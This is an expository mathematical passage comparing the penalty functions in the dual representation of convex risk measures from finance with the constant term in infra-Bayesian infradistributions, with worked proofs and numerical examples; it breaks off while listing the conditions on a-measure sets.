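# Penalty functions of convex risk measures and the constant term of infradistributions

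## What are convex risk measures and infradistributions, and why compare them?

Convex risk measures and infradistributions both assign a single number to an uncertain payoff when nobody trusts one probability distribution to describe the uncertainty. Convex risk measures come from mathematical finance, where the number is the amount of capital a bank must hold against a position before a supervisor should accept it. Infradistributions come from infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020 as part of research on AI alignment. There the number is the expected utility that an agent can count on. In both theories, the number is a worst case over many probability models, each of which has an extra number besides its probabilities. This extra number is called a penalty in finance, and in infra-Bayesianism it is a constant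 added to the expected payoff.

### Payoffs, measures and functionals

Let X be a set of states, exactly one of which is the actual state of the world. A payoff is a function f that gives every state x a real number f(x), with larger numbers better. Each payoff is bounded, meaning that its absolute value never exceeds some fixed number. The sup norm ‖f‖ is the largest absolute value that f takes or approaches, so ‖f − g‖ is the largest gap between the payoffs f and g in any state. With two states, the payoffs (3, −1) and (2, 1) are a distance of 2 apart.

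A measure m gives sets of states a nonnegative size, and the size of a union of disjoint sets is the sum of their sizes. The total mass of m is the size of X, and a probability measure is a measure with total mass 1. A signed measure may also give negative sizes. The integral m(f) weights each value of f by the mass that m puts on the corresponding state and adds up the results. For a probability measure μ, μ(f) is the expected value of f.

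A functional is a function whose inputs are themselves payoffs. Expectation is a linear functional: the expected value of a mixture of two payoffs is the same mixture of their expected values. A functional h is concave if mixing can only help,

h(pf + (1 − p)g) ≥ p·h(f) + (1 − p)·h(g) for every p between 0 and 1,

and convex if the inequality runs the other way. Worst cases produce concavity. Suppose that the probability of the first of two states is either 0.3 or 0.6, and let h(f) be the lower of the two expected values. A bet paying 1 in the first state has value 0.3, and a bet paying 1 in the second state has value 0.4. Half of each bet pays 0.5 for certain and has value 0.5, well above the average of 0.35, because the two halves hedge each other.

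### The convex conjugate

The tool common to both theories is easiest to see with a function of one real variable. Take φ(x) = x² and fix a slope, say 2. Among the lines 2x − k, those with large k run entirely below the graph of φ, and those with small k cut through it. The borderline case is the tangent 2x − 1, which touches the graph at x = 1. The convex conjugate φ* records the borderline k for every slope, so φ*(2) = 1, and in general

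φ*(y) = sup over x of (xy − φ(x)).

For φ(x) = x², the supremum is attained at x = y/2, so φ*(y) = y²/4. The function can be recovered from its conjugate. Every point of the graph lies on a tangent line, and no tangent line rises above the graph, so φ(x) is the supremum over y of xy − φ*(y). At x = 3, for instance, 3y − y²/4 reaches its maximum at y = 6, where it equals φ(3) = 9.

For the function |x|, lines with slopes between −1 and 1 fit under the graph with k = 0, and steeper lines do not fit for any k. Its conjugate is therefore 0 on the interval from −1 to 1 and infinite outside it. This happens because multiplying x by a positive number multiplies |x| by the same number. The same pattern of zeros and infinities appears for risk measures that scale in proportion to the position.

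For a concave function, the lines lie above the graph and an infimum replaces the supremum. When the variable is a payoff instead of a number, a linear functional replaces the slope. On suitable spaces every continuous linear functional is integration against a signed measure, so the product xy becomes the integral m(f). Recovering a convex function from its conjugate then requires that the function be lower semicontinuous (it may not jump upwards at a limit), and much of the technical work in both theories goes into conditions of this kind. Mathematicians call the correspondence between a function and its conjugate Legendre–Fenchel duality.

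### Convex risk measures

Value at Risk was for a long time the financial industry's standard measure of risk. It is the smallest amount of capital that keeps the probability of a shortfall at or below a chosen level. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, list its defects, the worst of which is that it can penalize diversification. Suppose the level is 5% and two loans default independently, each with probability 4% and a loss of 1. Either loan alone requires no capital, since 4% is below the limit. A portfolio with half of each loan has a 7.84% probability of some loss, so it requires capital of 0.5. Value at Risk also does not reflect how large the losses beyond the threshold are.

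*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) lists four properties that a measure of risk ρ ought to have. The first two are hard to dispute: a payoff that is better in every state has no greater risk, and adding a sure amount c lowers the risk by c. The third is subadditivity, ρ(f + g) ≤ ρ(f) + ρ(g), and the fourth is positive homogeneity, ρ(λf) = λρ(f) for λ ≥ 0. The paper calls a measure with all four properties coherent.

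Positive homogeneity is the doubtful one. It implies that if a position is acceptable, then a million copies of it are acceptable too. Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, objected that risk may grow faster than size, for example because a very large position is difficult to sell. They dropped both subadditivity and positive homogeneity and put the weaker requirement of convexity in their place. A convex risk measure is then a functional ρ with three properties:

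- monotonicity: if f ≥ g in every state, then ρ(f) ≤ ρ(g);
- cash invariance: ρ(f + c) = ρ(f) − c for every constant c;
- convexity: ρ(pf + (1 − p)g) ≤ p·ρ(f) + (1 − p)·ρ(g) for p between 0 and 1.

Every coherent risk measure satisfies all three. Cash invariance lets us interpret ρ(f) as required capital. A payoff is acceptable if its risk is zero or less. Adding c to f changes the risk to ρ(f) − c, which is zero or less exactly when c ≥ ρ(f). So ρ(f) is the smallest amount of money that makes f acceptable when added to it. If ρ(f) is negative, the holder could withdraw up to −ρ(f) and f would stay acceptable. Authors usually normalise ρ so that ρ(0) = 0, meaning an empty position needs no capital.

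One of Föllmer and Schied's examples is convex but not coherent. For a fixed probability measure P, it defines ρ(f) as the logarithm of the expected value of e^(−f) under P. A fair bet that wins or loses 1 then has a risk of about 0.43. Multiplying the stake by ten raises the risk to about 9.31, more than twenty times as much. Under positive homogeneity, which coherence requires, the risk would be exactly ten times as much.

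In *Putting order in risk measures* (2002), Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin gave their own axioms for convex risk measures and used duality to represent these measures. Föllmer and Weber credit the extension to both pairs independently, and also to a 2000 paper by David Heath, one of the four people who introduced coherent risk measures. In the representation, ρ(f) is the largest value, over probability measures, of the expected loss minus that measure's penalty.

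### Infradistributions

Infra-Bayesianism starts from a weakness in Bayesian learning. A Bayesian agent assigns prior probabilities to a set of hypotheses, each a full probabilistic description of its environment, and updates these probabilities as observations arrive. Theorems guarantee that its predictions converge to the truth if the true environment had positive prior probability. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives an example of what can happen otherwise. An agent assumes that it is watching a coin with an unknown bias and sets the probability of heads to (heads so far + 1)/(flips so far + 2). The actual sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. After seven flips, five of them heads, the agent gives heads a probability of two thirds, but the next eight flips are all tails. Because the runs keep doubling in length,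 the agent's predictions never converge.

A larger set of hypotheses would not fix this in general. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa, 2020; the forum names of Appel and Kosoy) points out that for a general AI the environment is the entire world, which contains the agent itself and possibly other agents more complex than it. The agent cannot hold an exact model of something so much bigger than itself, but it may still know something true about the world. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gave the example of an endless sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is zero and the odd-numbered bits follow no pattern that the agent could compute. The infra-Bayesian hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that make the even-numbered bits zero, with no restriction on the odd-numbered ones.

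A set of distributions gives a payoff a range of expected values, and infra-Bayesianism takes the lowest one. Misspecified hypotheses do not by themselves force this choice, since there are other rules for sets of distributions, such as minimax regret. Using the worst case guarantees that if the truth lies anywhere in the set, the agent's expected utility is at least the number it computed. Gelb illustrates the benefit with a betting game. Omega, an excellent predictor, asks one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. The player may decline to bet, or bet on the answer and win $1.10 if right and lose $1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian who assumes that his bet has no bearing on the truth, thinks the odds are favourable and bets. But Omega asks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one, so Bob wins only when he would have been right on both, which happens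 one time in four, and he loses an average of 47.5 cents a round. Ingrid uses the worst case, and her hypothesis contains every way in which Omega might pick the question. Every plan that involves betting has a negative worst case, so she declines.

Sets of probability distributions would be enough for all of this. Infradistributions add the constant term because of updating. Diffractor and Vanessa explain this with a fair coin that the agent sees before saying "heads" or "tails". In the first environment, the agent earns 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In the second, if the coin shows tails, it earns 0.5 whatever it says; if the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has no probabilities for the two environments, so it compares plans by their worst case. Among plans without randomisation, the best is always to say "tails", which yields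 0.5 on average in the first environment and 0.75 in the second. Matching the coin yields 1 in the first but only 0.25 in the second.

Now the coin comes up heads. If the agent looks only at what can still happen, either answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so it no longer has a reason to say "tails". To recover that reason, the agent has to weight the remaining reward by the probability of heads, 0.5, and add what the other branch contributed to the expected reward, which is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. "Tails" then has a worst case of 0.5 and "heads" one of 0.25, as before the flip. Each environment is now represented by a measure with total mass 0.5 and a constant. An infradistribution, in one of its two forms, is a set of such pairs.

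The other form is a functional h on payoffs that is monotone and concave, satisfies h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, and meets further continuity and compactness conditions. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy calls this form the more elegant of the two.

Two technical posts from 2020 built this theory. The first, dated 27 August, treats payoffs between 0 and 1 on compact spaces, and the second, from December, extends the theory to all bounded continuous payoffs on a much larger class of spaces. Kosoy and Appel describe the first three theorems of the August post, which establish when two sets of pairs are equivalent, as fairly elementary, and think it likely that some paper on convex analysis has already proved them in greater generality. They also acknowledge earlier work on sets of distributions and nonlinear expectations, and mainly present as new the extra data they attach to distributions to make updating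 consistent, and the link to reinforcement learning. Convex risk measures had attached a number to each distribution since 2002, but for a different purpose.

A note later added to the top of the introductory post warns that the sequence uses obsolete notation and recommends Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* to newcomers. The old posts are still necessary here because Gelb's introduction covers only closed convex sets of ordinary probability distributions, for which the constant term is always zero.

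### One sign convention, two questions

A convex risk measure ρ gives larger values to worse payoffs, while an infradistribution gives larger values to better ones, so one of them has to change sign. From here on, we set h = −ρ, so that h is the value of a payoff. The properties then translate as follows.

| | Risk measure ρ | Value functional h = −ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff improves in every state | ρ does not rise | h does not fall |
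| Constant c added | ρ(f + c) = ρ(f) − c | h(f + c) = h(f) + c |
| Mixtures of payoffs | ρ is convex | h is concave |
| Acceptable payoffs | ρ(f) ≤ 0 | h(f) ≥ 0 |

Economists already use −ρ to model preferences. In the models that Föllmer and Weber survey, −ρ replaces expected utility for a decision-maker who doubts the probabilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 model corresponds to a coherent ρ, and the 2006 model of Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini to a convex one. An infradistribution replaces expected utility in the same way for an artificial agent.

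The correspondence is not exact. The second row of the table holds for every convex risk measure, but the definition of an infradistribution requires only h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, which leaves the values at other constants open. A convex risk measure subtracts a penalty from an expected loss, and an infradistribution adds a constant to an expected value. Is the constant the penalty with its sign reversed, or does the change from ρ to h already account for the sign? And do the continuity and compactness conditions match, or does one theory admit functionals that the other rules out? No published comparison of the two theories seems to exist, so these questions have to be answered from their definitions and theorems.

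## How does a convex risk measure become a worst case over penalised probabilities?

The three axioms for a convex risk measure do not involve probabilities. They compare payoffs state by state, add constants and form mixtures. Yet if the set X of states is finite, every convex risk measure ρ has the form

ρ(f) = sup over μ of (μ(−f) − α(μ)),

where μ runs over all probability measures on X, μ(−f) is the expected loss under μ, and the penalty function α gives each μ a real number or +∞. Föllmer and Schied proved this theorem in their 2002 paper.

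Conversely, every penalty function α with a finite infimum defines a convex risk measure. For a fixed μ with a finite penalty, μ(−f) − α(μ) does not rise when f improves in every state, falls by c when f increases by a constant c, and is affine in f. The supremum over μ is therefore monotone, cash-invariant and convex.

An infinite penalty excludes a measure from the worst case, while a finite penalty lets it affect the result only when the expected loss under it is large enough. Take two states and two models. The neutral model gives each state probability 0.5 and has penalty 0. The pessimistic model gives the first state probability 0.9 and has penalty 1. All other measures have an infinite penalty. The payoff (−1, 1) has an expected loss of 0 under the neutral model and 0.8 under the pessimistic one. Subtracting the penalty turns the 0.8 into −0.2, so ρ is 0 and the pessimistic model has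 no effect. For the payoff (−4, 4), the expected losses are 0 and 3.2. Subtracting the penalty leaves 2.2 under the pessimistic model, so the required capital ρ is 2.2. Föllmer and Weber describe the probability measures in this formula as stress tests, and the penalty as indicating how seriously to take each test.

### Acceptance sets

Föllmer and Schied's proof starts from the acceptance set A, the set of payoffs with ρ(f) ≤ 0. In the example, a payoff (f₁, f₂) is acceptable if it satisfies both

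0.5f₁ + 0.5f₂ ≥ 0 and 0.9f₁ + 0.1f₂ ≥ −1.

Each model defines a line in the plane, and A is the region on the acceptable side of both lines. A model's penalty sets the position of its line, because it is the largest expected loss the supervisor tolerates under that model. The supervisor tolerates an expected loss of up to 1 under the pessimistic model and none under the neutral one.

The set A determines ρ, since ρ(f) is the smallest c for which f + c belongs to A. *Monetary Measures of Risk* (Hamel, 2018) gives a one-to-one correspondence between risk measures and sets that meet four conditions. Such a set contains every payoff better than one of its members, contains any payoff that enters the set when any amount of cash, however small, is added, contains some sure amount, and limits how much cash a holder can withdraw from any position while keeping it in the set. Under this correspondence,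 ρ is convex exactly when A is convex, and positively homogeneous exactly when A is a cone, meaning that it contains every positive multiple of its members. Value at Risk is not convex, as the two loans in the previous section show.

If the acceptance set A is convex, cash invariance makes the risk measure ρ convex too. For any payoffs f and g, both f + ρ(f) and g + ρ(g) have risk zero, so both belong to A. Since A is convex, it also contains their mixture with weights p and 1 − p, which is pf + (1 − p)g plus the sure amount pρ(f) + (1 − p)ρ(g). That amount is therefore enough capital for pf + (1 − p)g, which is the convexity inequality. Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin (2010), in *On the penalty function and on continuity properties of risk measures*, use this argument to derive convexity from the weaker axiom that the risk of a mixture must not exceed the larger of the two risks.

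### The proof on a finite state space

With finitely many states, say n, a payoff is a list of n numbers, so A is a subset of n-dimensional space. A is convex, and it is closed because a convex function that takes only finite values on this space is continuous. Föllmer and Schied use the finiteness of the state space nowhere else. On an infinite state space, they have to assume that A is closed in a suitable topology.

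Define the penalty as the largest expected loss under μ among acceptable payoffs:

α(μ) = sup over f in A of μ(−f).

For any payoff g, the payoff g + ρ(g) is acceptable, so its expected loss μ(−g) − ρ(g) is at most α(μ). Hence ρ(g) ≥ μ(−g) − α(μ) for every μ, which is one half of the theorem.

For the other half, take any number c below ρ(g). It remains to find a probability measure μ with μ(−g) − α(μ) > c.

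1. *Separate.* Since ρ(g + c) = ρ(g) − c > 0, the payoff g + c lies outside A. A hyperplane strictly separates a closed convex set from any point outside it. So there are weights w(x), one for each state, such that the weighted sum w(f) = Σ w(x)f(x) has a finite infimum b over A, while w(g + c) < b.

2. *Show that the weights are nonnegative.* Suppose that w(x) were negative for some state x. Take an acceptable f and raise its value in that state by t. By monotonicity the new payoff is still acceptable, for every t > 0. But its weighted sum is w(f) + t·w(x), which falls below b when t is large. This is a contradiction.

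3. *Give the weights total mass one.* The weights are not all zero, or else w(g + c) would equal b. Their sum is therefore positive, and dividing the weights and b by it leaves the hyperplane where it was. The result is a probability measure μ with μ(g + c) < inf over f in A of μ(f). The right-hand side is −α(μ).

4. *Read off the inequality.* Because μ has mass one, μ(g + c) = μ(g) + c. So c < μ(−g) − α(μ), as required.

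Since c was any number below ρ(g), the supremum of μ(−g) − α(μ) is at least ρ(g), and the theorem follows.

In the example, take g = (−4, 4), whose risk is 2.2, and c = 2. Under the pessimistic model, the payoff g + c = (−2, 6) has an expected value of −1.2, while every acceptable payoff has an expected value of at least −1. The line 0.9f₁ + 0.1f₂ = −1 therefore separates g + c from the acceptable payoffs. Its coefficients are the probabilities of the pessimistic model, and its constant is minus the penalty.

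By cash invariance, c < ρ(g) is equivalent to g + c being outside A. Cash invariance also makes mass one the right choice when rescaling, because adding a sure amount c to g has to change its expected value by exactly c, just as it changes the required capital by c. Convex duality gives the stronger result that no other total mass is possible.

### From the conjugate to probabilities

The duality route of Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin, as their later account explains, starts from the Fenchel–Moreau theorem, by which a convex, lower semicontinuous function that is finite somewhere equals the conjugate of its conjugate. For a finite convex risk measure on a finite state space, this gives

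ρ(f) = sup over m of (m(−f) − α(m)), with α(m) = sup over f of (m(−f) − ρ(f)).

At this stage m ranges over all signed measures. Monotonicity and cash invariance make α(m) infinite for every m that is not a probability measure, so only probability measures remain.

Suppose first that m gives a state x weight −s, where s > 0. Let f pay t > 0 in x and nothing elsewhere. Then m(−f) = ts, and ρ(f) ≤ ρ(0) by monotonicity, so α(m) ≥ ts − ρ(0). Since this holds for every t > 0, α(m) is infinite.

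Now suppose that m has total mass λ. For the constant payoff c, m(−c) = −λc and ρ(c) = ρ(0) − c, so

m(−c) − ρ(c) = (1 − λ)c − ρ(0).

The expression is bounded only if λ = 1. If λ is 0.8, c = 100 gives 20 − ρ(0), and larger c gives more. If λ is 1.2, the expression grows without bound as c becomes more negative.

Frittelli (2010), in *Lectures for the Course on Foundations of Mathematical Finance*, states the result axiom by axiom. If a functional is monotone, only positive elements of the dual space have a finite penalty. If it is cash-invariant, only elements that assign the value 1 to the constant payoff 1 have a finite penalty. The result holds for any payoff space and dual space to which the Fenchel–Moreau theorem applies, including spaces of unbounded payoffs.

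The two routes are similar, because the usual proof of the Fenchel–Moreau theorem also separates a point from a convex set, in this case the region on or above the graph of ρ. A pair (f, r) lies in this region when r ≥ ρ(f), which by cash invariance means that f + r is acceptable. The region and A therefore determine each other.

Hamel's derivation makes the connection in one calculation. Split a payoff f into an acceptable payoff a and a sure amount c, which may be negative. Among all such splits, the largest possible c is −ρ(f). Substituting this into the conjugate gives

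α(m) = sup over a in A of m(−a) + sup over c of (1 − λ)c.

The first term is the acceptance-set formula, and it is infinite if m is negative anywhere. The second is 0 if λ = 1 and infinite otherwise.

Föllmer and Schied's approach lets one interpret the penalty as the tolerance a supervisor applies to each model. The conjugate is better for the comparison with infradistributions because it shows the effect of each axiom separately. The calculation above shows that cash additivity is the axiom that excludes measures with total mass other than 1, and an infradistribution need not be cash-additive.

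### The minimal penalty

For a probability measure μ, there are now two formulas for the penalty:

α(μ) = sup over f in A of μ(−f) = sup over all f of (μ(−f) − ρ(f)).

Hamel's calculation implies that they agree, but this can also be shown directly. If f is acceptable, then ρ(f) ≤ 0, so μ(−f) ≤ μ(−f) − ρ(f). The supremum over all payoffs is therefore at least as large as the supremum over acceptable ones. Conversely, for any f, the payoff f + ρ(f) is acceptable and has expected loss μ(−f) − ρ(f), so the supremum over acceptable payoffs is at least as large as the supremum over all payoffs. In financial terms, the penalty of μ is the largest amount by which the expected loss under μ can exceed the required capital.

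Adding a constant to f does not change μ(−f) − ρ(f), so one can also take the supremum over only the fair bets under μ, which are the payoffs with μ(f) = 0. In this version, which appears in Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin's 2010 paper, α(μ) is the supremum of −ρ(f) over fair bets, or the most cash a holder could withdraw from a bet that is fair under μ. In the two-model example, let μ give the first state probability 0.7. The fair bets are then the multiples of (−3, 7). A bet of t(−3, 7) has an expected loss of −2t under the neutral model and 2t under the pessimistic one, so its risk is the larger of −2t and 2t − 1. The lowest possible risk is −0.5, at t = 0.25, so α(μ) = 0.5.

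But this measure had an infinite penalty in the example. Both penalties produce the same ρ, so a risk measure does not determine its penalty function, only the smallest one. If a penalty β represents ρ, then ρ(f) ≥ μ(−f) − β(μ) for every f and μ, which rearranges to β(μ) ≥ μ(−f) − ρ(f). Taking the supremum over f gives β(μ) ≥ α(μ) for every μ, so α is the pointwise minimal penalty for ρ.

A symmetric example shows the reason. With two states, write q for the probability of the first. Let β be 0 at q = 0.4 and q = 0.6, and infinite elsewhere. Then ρ(f) is the larger of the two expected losses

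−(0.4f₁ + 0.6f₂) and −(0.6f₁ + 0.4f₂).

For a fixed payoff, the expected loss −(qf₁ + (1 − q)f₂) is linear in q, so over the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 it is largest at an endpoint. Any nonnegative penalties strictly between the endpoints therefore give the same risk measure, whether the penalty is 0 throughout or 7 at q = 0.5.

The minimal penalty is 0 on the interval and infinite outside it. For instance, the payoff (−2, 3) has expected values 1 and 0 under the two original models, so it is acceptable, but its expected loss at q = 0.7 is 0.5. All its positive multiples are acceptable too, so the expected loss at q = 0.7 has no upper bound across acceptable payoffs.

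Non-minimal penalties arise naturally, for example when a bank has to satisfy several supervisors who use different risk measures. Its required capital is then the largest of their requirements. Föllmer and Schied show that the smallest of the supervisors' penalties at each measure is a penalty for the combined requirement, provided that these penalties have a common lower bound. If one supervisor trusts only q = 0.4 and the other only q = 0.6, the result is the penalty β above, which represents the combined risk measure but is not minimal.

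### When is the penalty unique?

The penalty β in the symmetric example is not convex, because it is infinite between two points where it is 0. If we allow only convex and lower semicontinuous penalties, the penalty is unique. Let β be such a penalty, and extend it to all signed measures by setting it to +∞ outside the probability measures. Its conjugate at the payoff −f is the supremum over μ of μ(−f) − β(μ), which is ρ(f). Conjugating again gives, at μ, the supremum over f of μ(−f) − ρ(f), which is α(μ). By the Fenchel–Moreau theorem, conjugating twice returns β, so β = α.

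Lower semicontinuity is also necessary. A penalty that is 0 on the open interval between 0.4 and 0.6 and infinite elsewhere is convex, and it differs from the minimal penalty only at the two endpoints. It gives the same ρ because the expected loss gets arbitrarily close to its values at those endpoints. Unlike this penalty, the minimal penalty is lower semicontinuous, so on a finite state space some μ attains the supremum in the representation.

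Hernández-Hernández and Pérez-Hernández (2012), in *Characterization of the minimal penalty of a convex risk measure*, study the same question on general probability spaces, asking whether a given penalty is the minimal one for the risk measure it defines. This matters in portfolio optimisation because the dual problem may be badly posed if the penalty is not minimal. They show that a minimal penalty is always convex and lower semicontinuous. Their lemma for the converse assumes only lower semicontinuity, which is not enough, because the penalty on the two points 0.4 and 0.6 is lower semicontinuous but not minimal. Their proof takes the conjugate twice, so it works if convexity is also assumed.

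Uniqueness also depends on how widely payoffs can vary. The formula for α(μ) can give a high penalty only if some payoffs differ greatly between states. *The Structure of Variational Preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2014) examines this for decision-makers who judge each option by the minimum, over probability measures, of its expected utility plus a penalty. If utility is unbounded, only one convex, lower semicontinuous penalty with minimum 0 represents the preferences. If utility is bounded, there is a smallest and a largest such penalty, and every convex, lower semicontinuous function between them represents the same preferences. The smallest never exceeds the length of the interval of possible utilities. With utilities between 0 and 1, it is at most 1 everywhere, even at measures where the largest penalty is infinite. Convex risk measures on all bounded payoffs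 avoid this problem because no single bound applies to all the payoffs.

If a risk measure is normalised, meaning ρ(0) = 0, then its minimal penalty α has infimum 0, because setting f = 0 in the representation gives ρ(0) = sup over μ of −α(μ). So no penalty is negative, and on a finite state space at least one measure has penalty 0.

### Three standard penalties

The simplest example is the worst-case risk measure, which sets ρ(f) to the largest loss in any state. Its acceptance set contains exactly the payoffs that are nonnegative in every state. No such payoff has a positive expected loss under any probability measure μ, and the payoff 0 has an expected loss of 0, so α(μ) = 0 for every μ. So ρ(f) is the largest expected loss over all probability measures, with no penalty subtracted, and the measure that puts all its mass on the worst state attains this maximum.

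The other two examples use a reference measure P, which we assume gives every state positive probability. Average value at risk at level λ, where λ lies between 0 and 1, is the average of Value at Risk over all levels up to λ. It equals the average loss in the worst outcomes that together have probability λ under P. In Föllmer and Weber's dual representation, μ has penalty 0 if its density relative to P is at most 1/λ, and an infinite penalty otherwise. On a finite space, the density condition is μ(x) ≤ P(x)/λ for every state x. To maximise the expected loss under this cap, one raises the worst state's probability to its cap, then the next worst state's, and so on until the total reaches 1. All the mass then lies on the worst outcomes with total probability λ under P.

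For the two loans at level 5%, the cap allows a measure to multiply each probability by up to 20. A single loan's default probability rises from 0.04 to 0.8, so the required capital is 0.8. For the portfolio with half of each loan, the probability of a double default rises from 0.0016 to 0.032. The remaining 0.968 goes to outcomes with one default, where the loss is 0.5. The required capital is 0.032 + 0.484 = 0.516, so diversification now reduces the requirement instead of raising it.

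The third example is the logarithmic measure from the previous section, ρ(f) = log P(e^(−f)), known as the entropic risk measure. Its minimal penalty is the relative entropy

H(μ|P) = Σ μ(x)·log(μ(x)/P(x)),

a measure of how far μ departs from P. It is zero if μ = P and positive otherwise. To derive the penalty, fix a payoff f and shift probability towards the states where f is low:

μ_f(x) = P(x)·e^(−f(x)) / P(e^(−f)).

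Taking logarithms gives log(μ_f(x)/P(x)) = −f(x) − ρ(f). The average of both sides under an arbitrary μ is

μ(−f) − ρ(f) = H(μ|P) − H(μ|μ_f).

Since relative entropy is never negative, the left side is at most H(μ|P). If μ gives every state positive probability, the payoff f(x) = −log(μ(x)/P(x)) makes μ_f equal to μ, and the left side equals H(μ|P). If μ gives some states probability 0, the left side approaches H(μ|P) as the payoff in those states grows without limit. So α(μ) = H(μ|P).

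The identity also gives the worst model for each payoff f, which is μ_f. For a fair bet that wins or loses 1, μ_f raises the probability of losing from 0.5 to about 0.88. The expected loss becomes 0.76, the penalty is 0.33, and the difference is the risk of 0.43. When the stake is 10, the larger possible loss outweighs the penalty for moving further from P, so μ_f makes losing almost certain. The expected loss is then nearly 10, but the penalty is only about 0.69, because relative entropy never exceeds log 2 with two equally likely states. The risk is therefore about 9.31.

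A parameter γ > 0 adjusts the strength of the penalty. The risk measure (1/γ)·log P(e^(−γf)) has penalty H(μ|P)/γ. According to Föllmer and Weber, it approaches the expected loss under P as γ falls to 0, and the worst-case risk measure as γ grows without bound. This is because the penalty for any departure from P is very large when γ is small and close to zero when γ is large.

Average value at risk and the entropic measure both have what Föllmer and Schied (2008), in *Convex and coherent risk measures*, call divergence penalties. For a convex function g, the penalty of μ is the expected value under P of g applied to the density of μ with respect to P. The function g(y) = y log y gives relative entropy, and the function that is 0 up to 1/λ and infinite beyond gives the penalty for average value at risk.

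The following table applies the three measures to the fair bet, with P giving each state probability 0.5.

| Risk measure | Minimal penalty of μ | Risk at stake 1 | Risk at stake 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0 for every μ | 1 | 10 |
| Average value at risk, λ = 0.8 | 0 if μ(x) ≤ P(x)/0.8 in every state, otherwise ∞ | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Entropic | H(μ\|P) | 0.43 | 9.31 |

### Coherent risk measures

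A convex risk measure is coherent, meaning that it scales in proportion to the stake, exactly when its minimal penalty takes only the values 0 and ∞. The worst-case risk measure and average value at risk are both coherent.

Suppose first that α is always 0 or ∞. Then ρ(f) is the supremum of the expected loss over the measures μ with α(μ) = 0. Multiplying f by a positive number multiplies every expected loss, and therefore the supremum, by that number. So ρ is positively homogeneous, and a convex risk measure with this property is coherent.

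Conversely, suppose that ρ is coherent. Then A contains the payoff 0, so α(μ) ≥ 0 for every μ. If no acceptable payoff has a positive expected loss under μ, then α(μ) = 0. If some acceptable f has an expected loss of s > 0 under μ, then positive homogeneity makes tf acceptable for every t > 0. The expected loss of tf is ts, which grows without bound, so α(μ) is infinite.

The equivalence holds only for the minimal penalty. The symmetric risk measure with q = 0.4 and q = 0.6 is coherent, but a penalty function that equals 7 at q = 0.5 also represents it.

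For coherent measures, the penalty thus reduces to a closed convex set of probability measures, and the risk is the largest expected loss over this set. Föllmer and Knispel, in *Convex Risk Measures*, trace this form to Peter Huber's work in robust statistics, which predates the theory of risk measures. Coherent risk measures appear there as "upper expectations", and Huber proves the representation for finite sets of states. Föllmer and Knispel also find convex risk measures, up to a change of sign, in Deprez and Gerber's work on insurance premiums, but without the representation by penalised probabilities.

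## How does an infradistribution become a set of affine measures?

Since an infradistribution need not be cash-additive, its representation can contain measures of any total mass, each paired with a constant. An affine measure, or a-measure, is a pair (m, b), where m is a nonnegative measure with finite total mass and b ≥ 0 is a number. It gives a payoff f the value m(f) + b. We can also write the pair as (λμ, b), where λ is the total mass of m and μ is a probability measure, and the value is then λμ(f) + b. A set H of a-measures gives each payoff the lowest value that its members give:

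h(f) = inf over (m, b) in H of (m(f) + b).

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a learning agent whose beliefs are a finite set of such pairs. The agent chooses the action with the highest h.

In Kosoy and Appel's December 2020 version of the theory, the payoffs are the bounded continuous functions on a Polish space X, a set written C_b(X). A space is Polish if it has a countable dense subset and its topology comes from a metric in which every Cauchy sequence converges. Finite sets, the natural numbers, the real line and the set of infinite bit sequences are all Polish. The earlier version, with payoffs between 0 and 1, also needs signed measures.

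### One state

With a single state, a payoff is just a number x and a measure is just a total mass λ. An a-measure is then the line λx + b, with slope λ and intercept b. Take the two lines 2x and 0.5x + 0.5, which cross at x = 1/3. The lower of the two is

h(x) = 2x for x ≤ 1/3, and h(x) = 0.5x + 0.5 for x ≥ 1/3.

The graph of h passes through (0, 0) and (1, 1). It rises steeply up to the corner at (1/3, 2/3) and more slowly after it, so h is increasing and concave.

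Many other lines lie on or above this graph. A line with slope 1 does if it passes on or above the corner, which means b ≥ 1/3. A line with any slope λ between 0.5 and 2 needs b ≥ (2 − λ)/3. However large b is, a line steeper than 2 drops below the graph far to the left, and a line flatter than 0.5 drops below it far to the right. We can add all the permitted lines to the original two without changing h, because none of them falls below the graph. The result is the set H of all (λ, b) with 0.5 ≤ λ ≤ 2 and b ≥ (2 − λ)/3. In the plane of slopes and intercepts, H is a vertical strip cut off from below by the segment from (2, 0) to (0.5, 0.5).

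### The conditions on the set

An infradistribution in set form is a set H of a-measures that meets five conditions. The first three (convexity, closure and upper completeness) make H as large as possible without changing h, as in the one-state example.

H is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. If (m, b) and (m′, b′) give f the values 3 and 5, their equal mixture gives it 4. A mixture's value is never below the lower of the two values it combines, so adding mixtures to a set doesn't change any infimum.

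This makes it easy to combine hypotheses. When the agent of Aryal and colleagues has several hypotheses but no probabilities for them, it takes the union of their sets. The value under the union is the lowest of the values under the separate hypotheses. The union is usually not convex, but its convex hull gives the same values. When the agent has probabilities, it uses them as weights and forms all weighted sums with one member from each set, and h becomes the weighted average of the separate value functionals.

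H is closed, which means that it contains the limits of its members. Members converge if their constants converge and their measures mₙ converge to a measure m, in the sense that mₙ(f) converges to m(f) for every payoff f. The value that the limit gives to f is then the limit of the values that the members give to f, so it cannot lie below their infimum.

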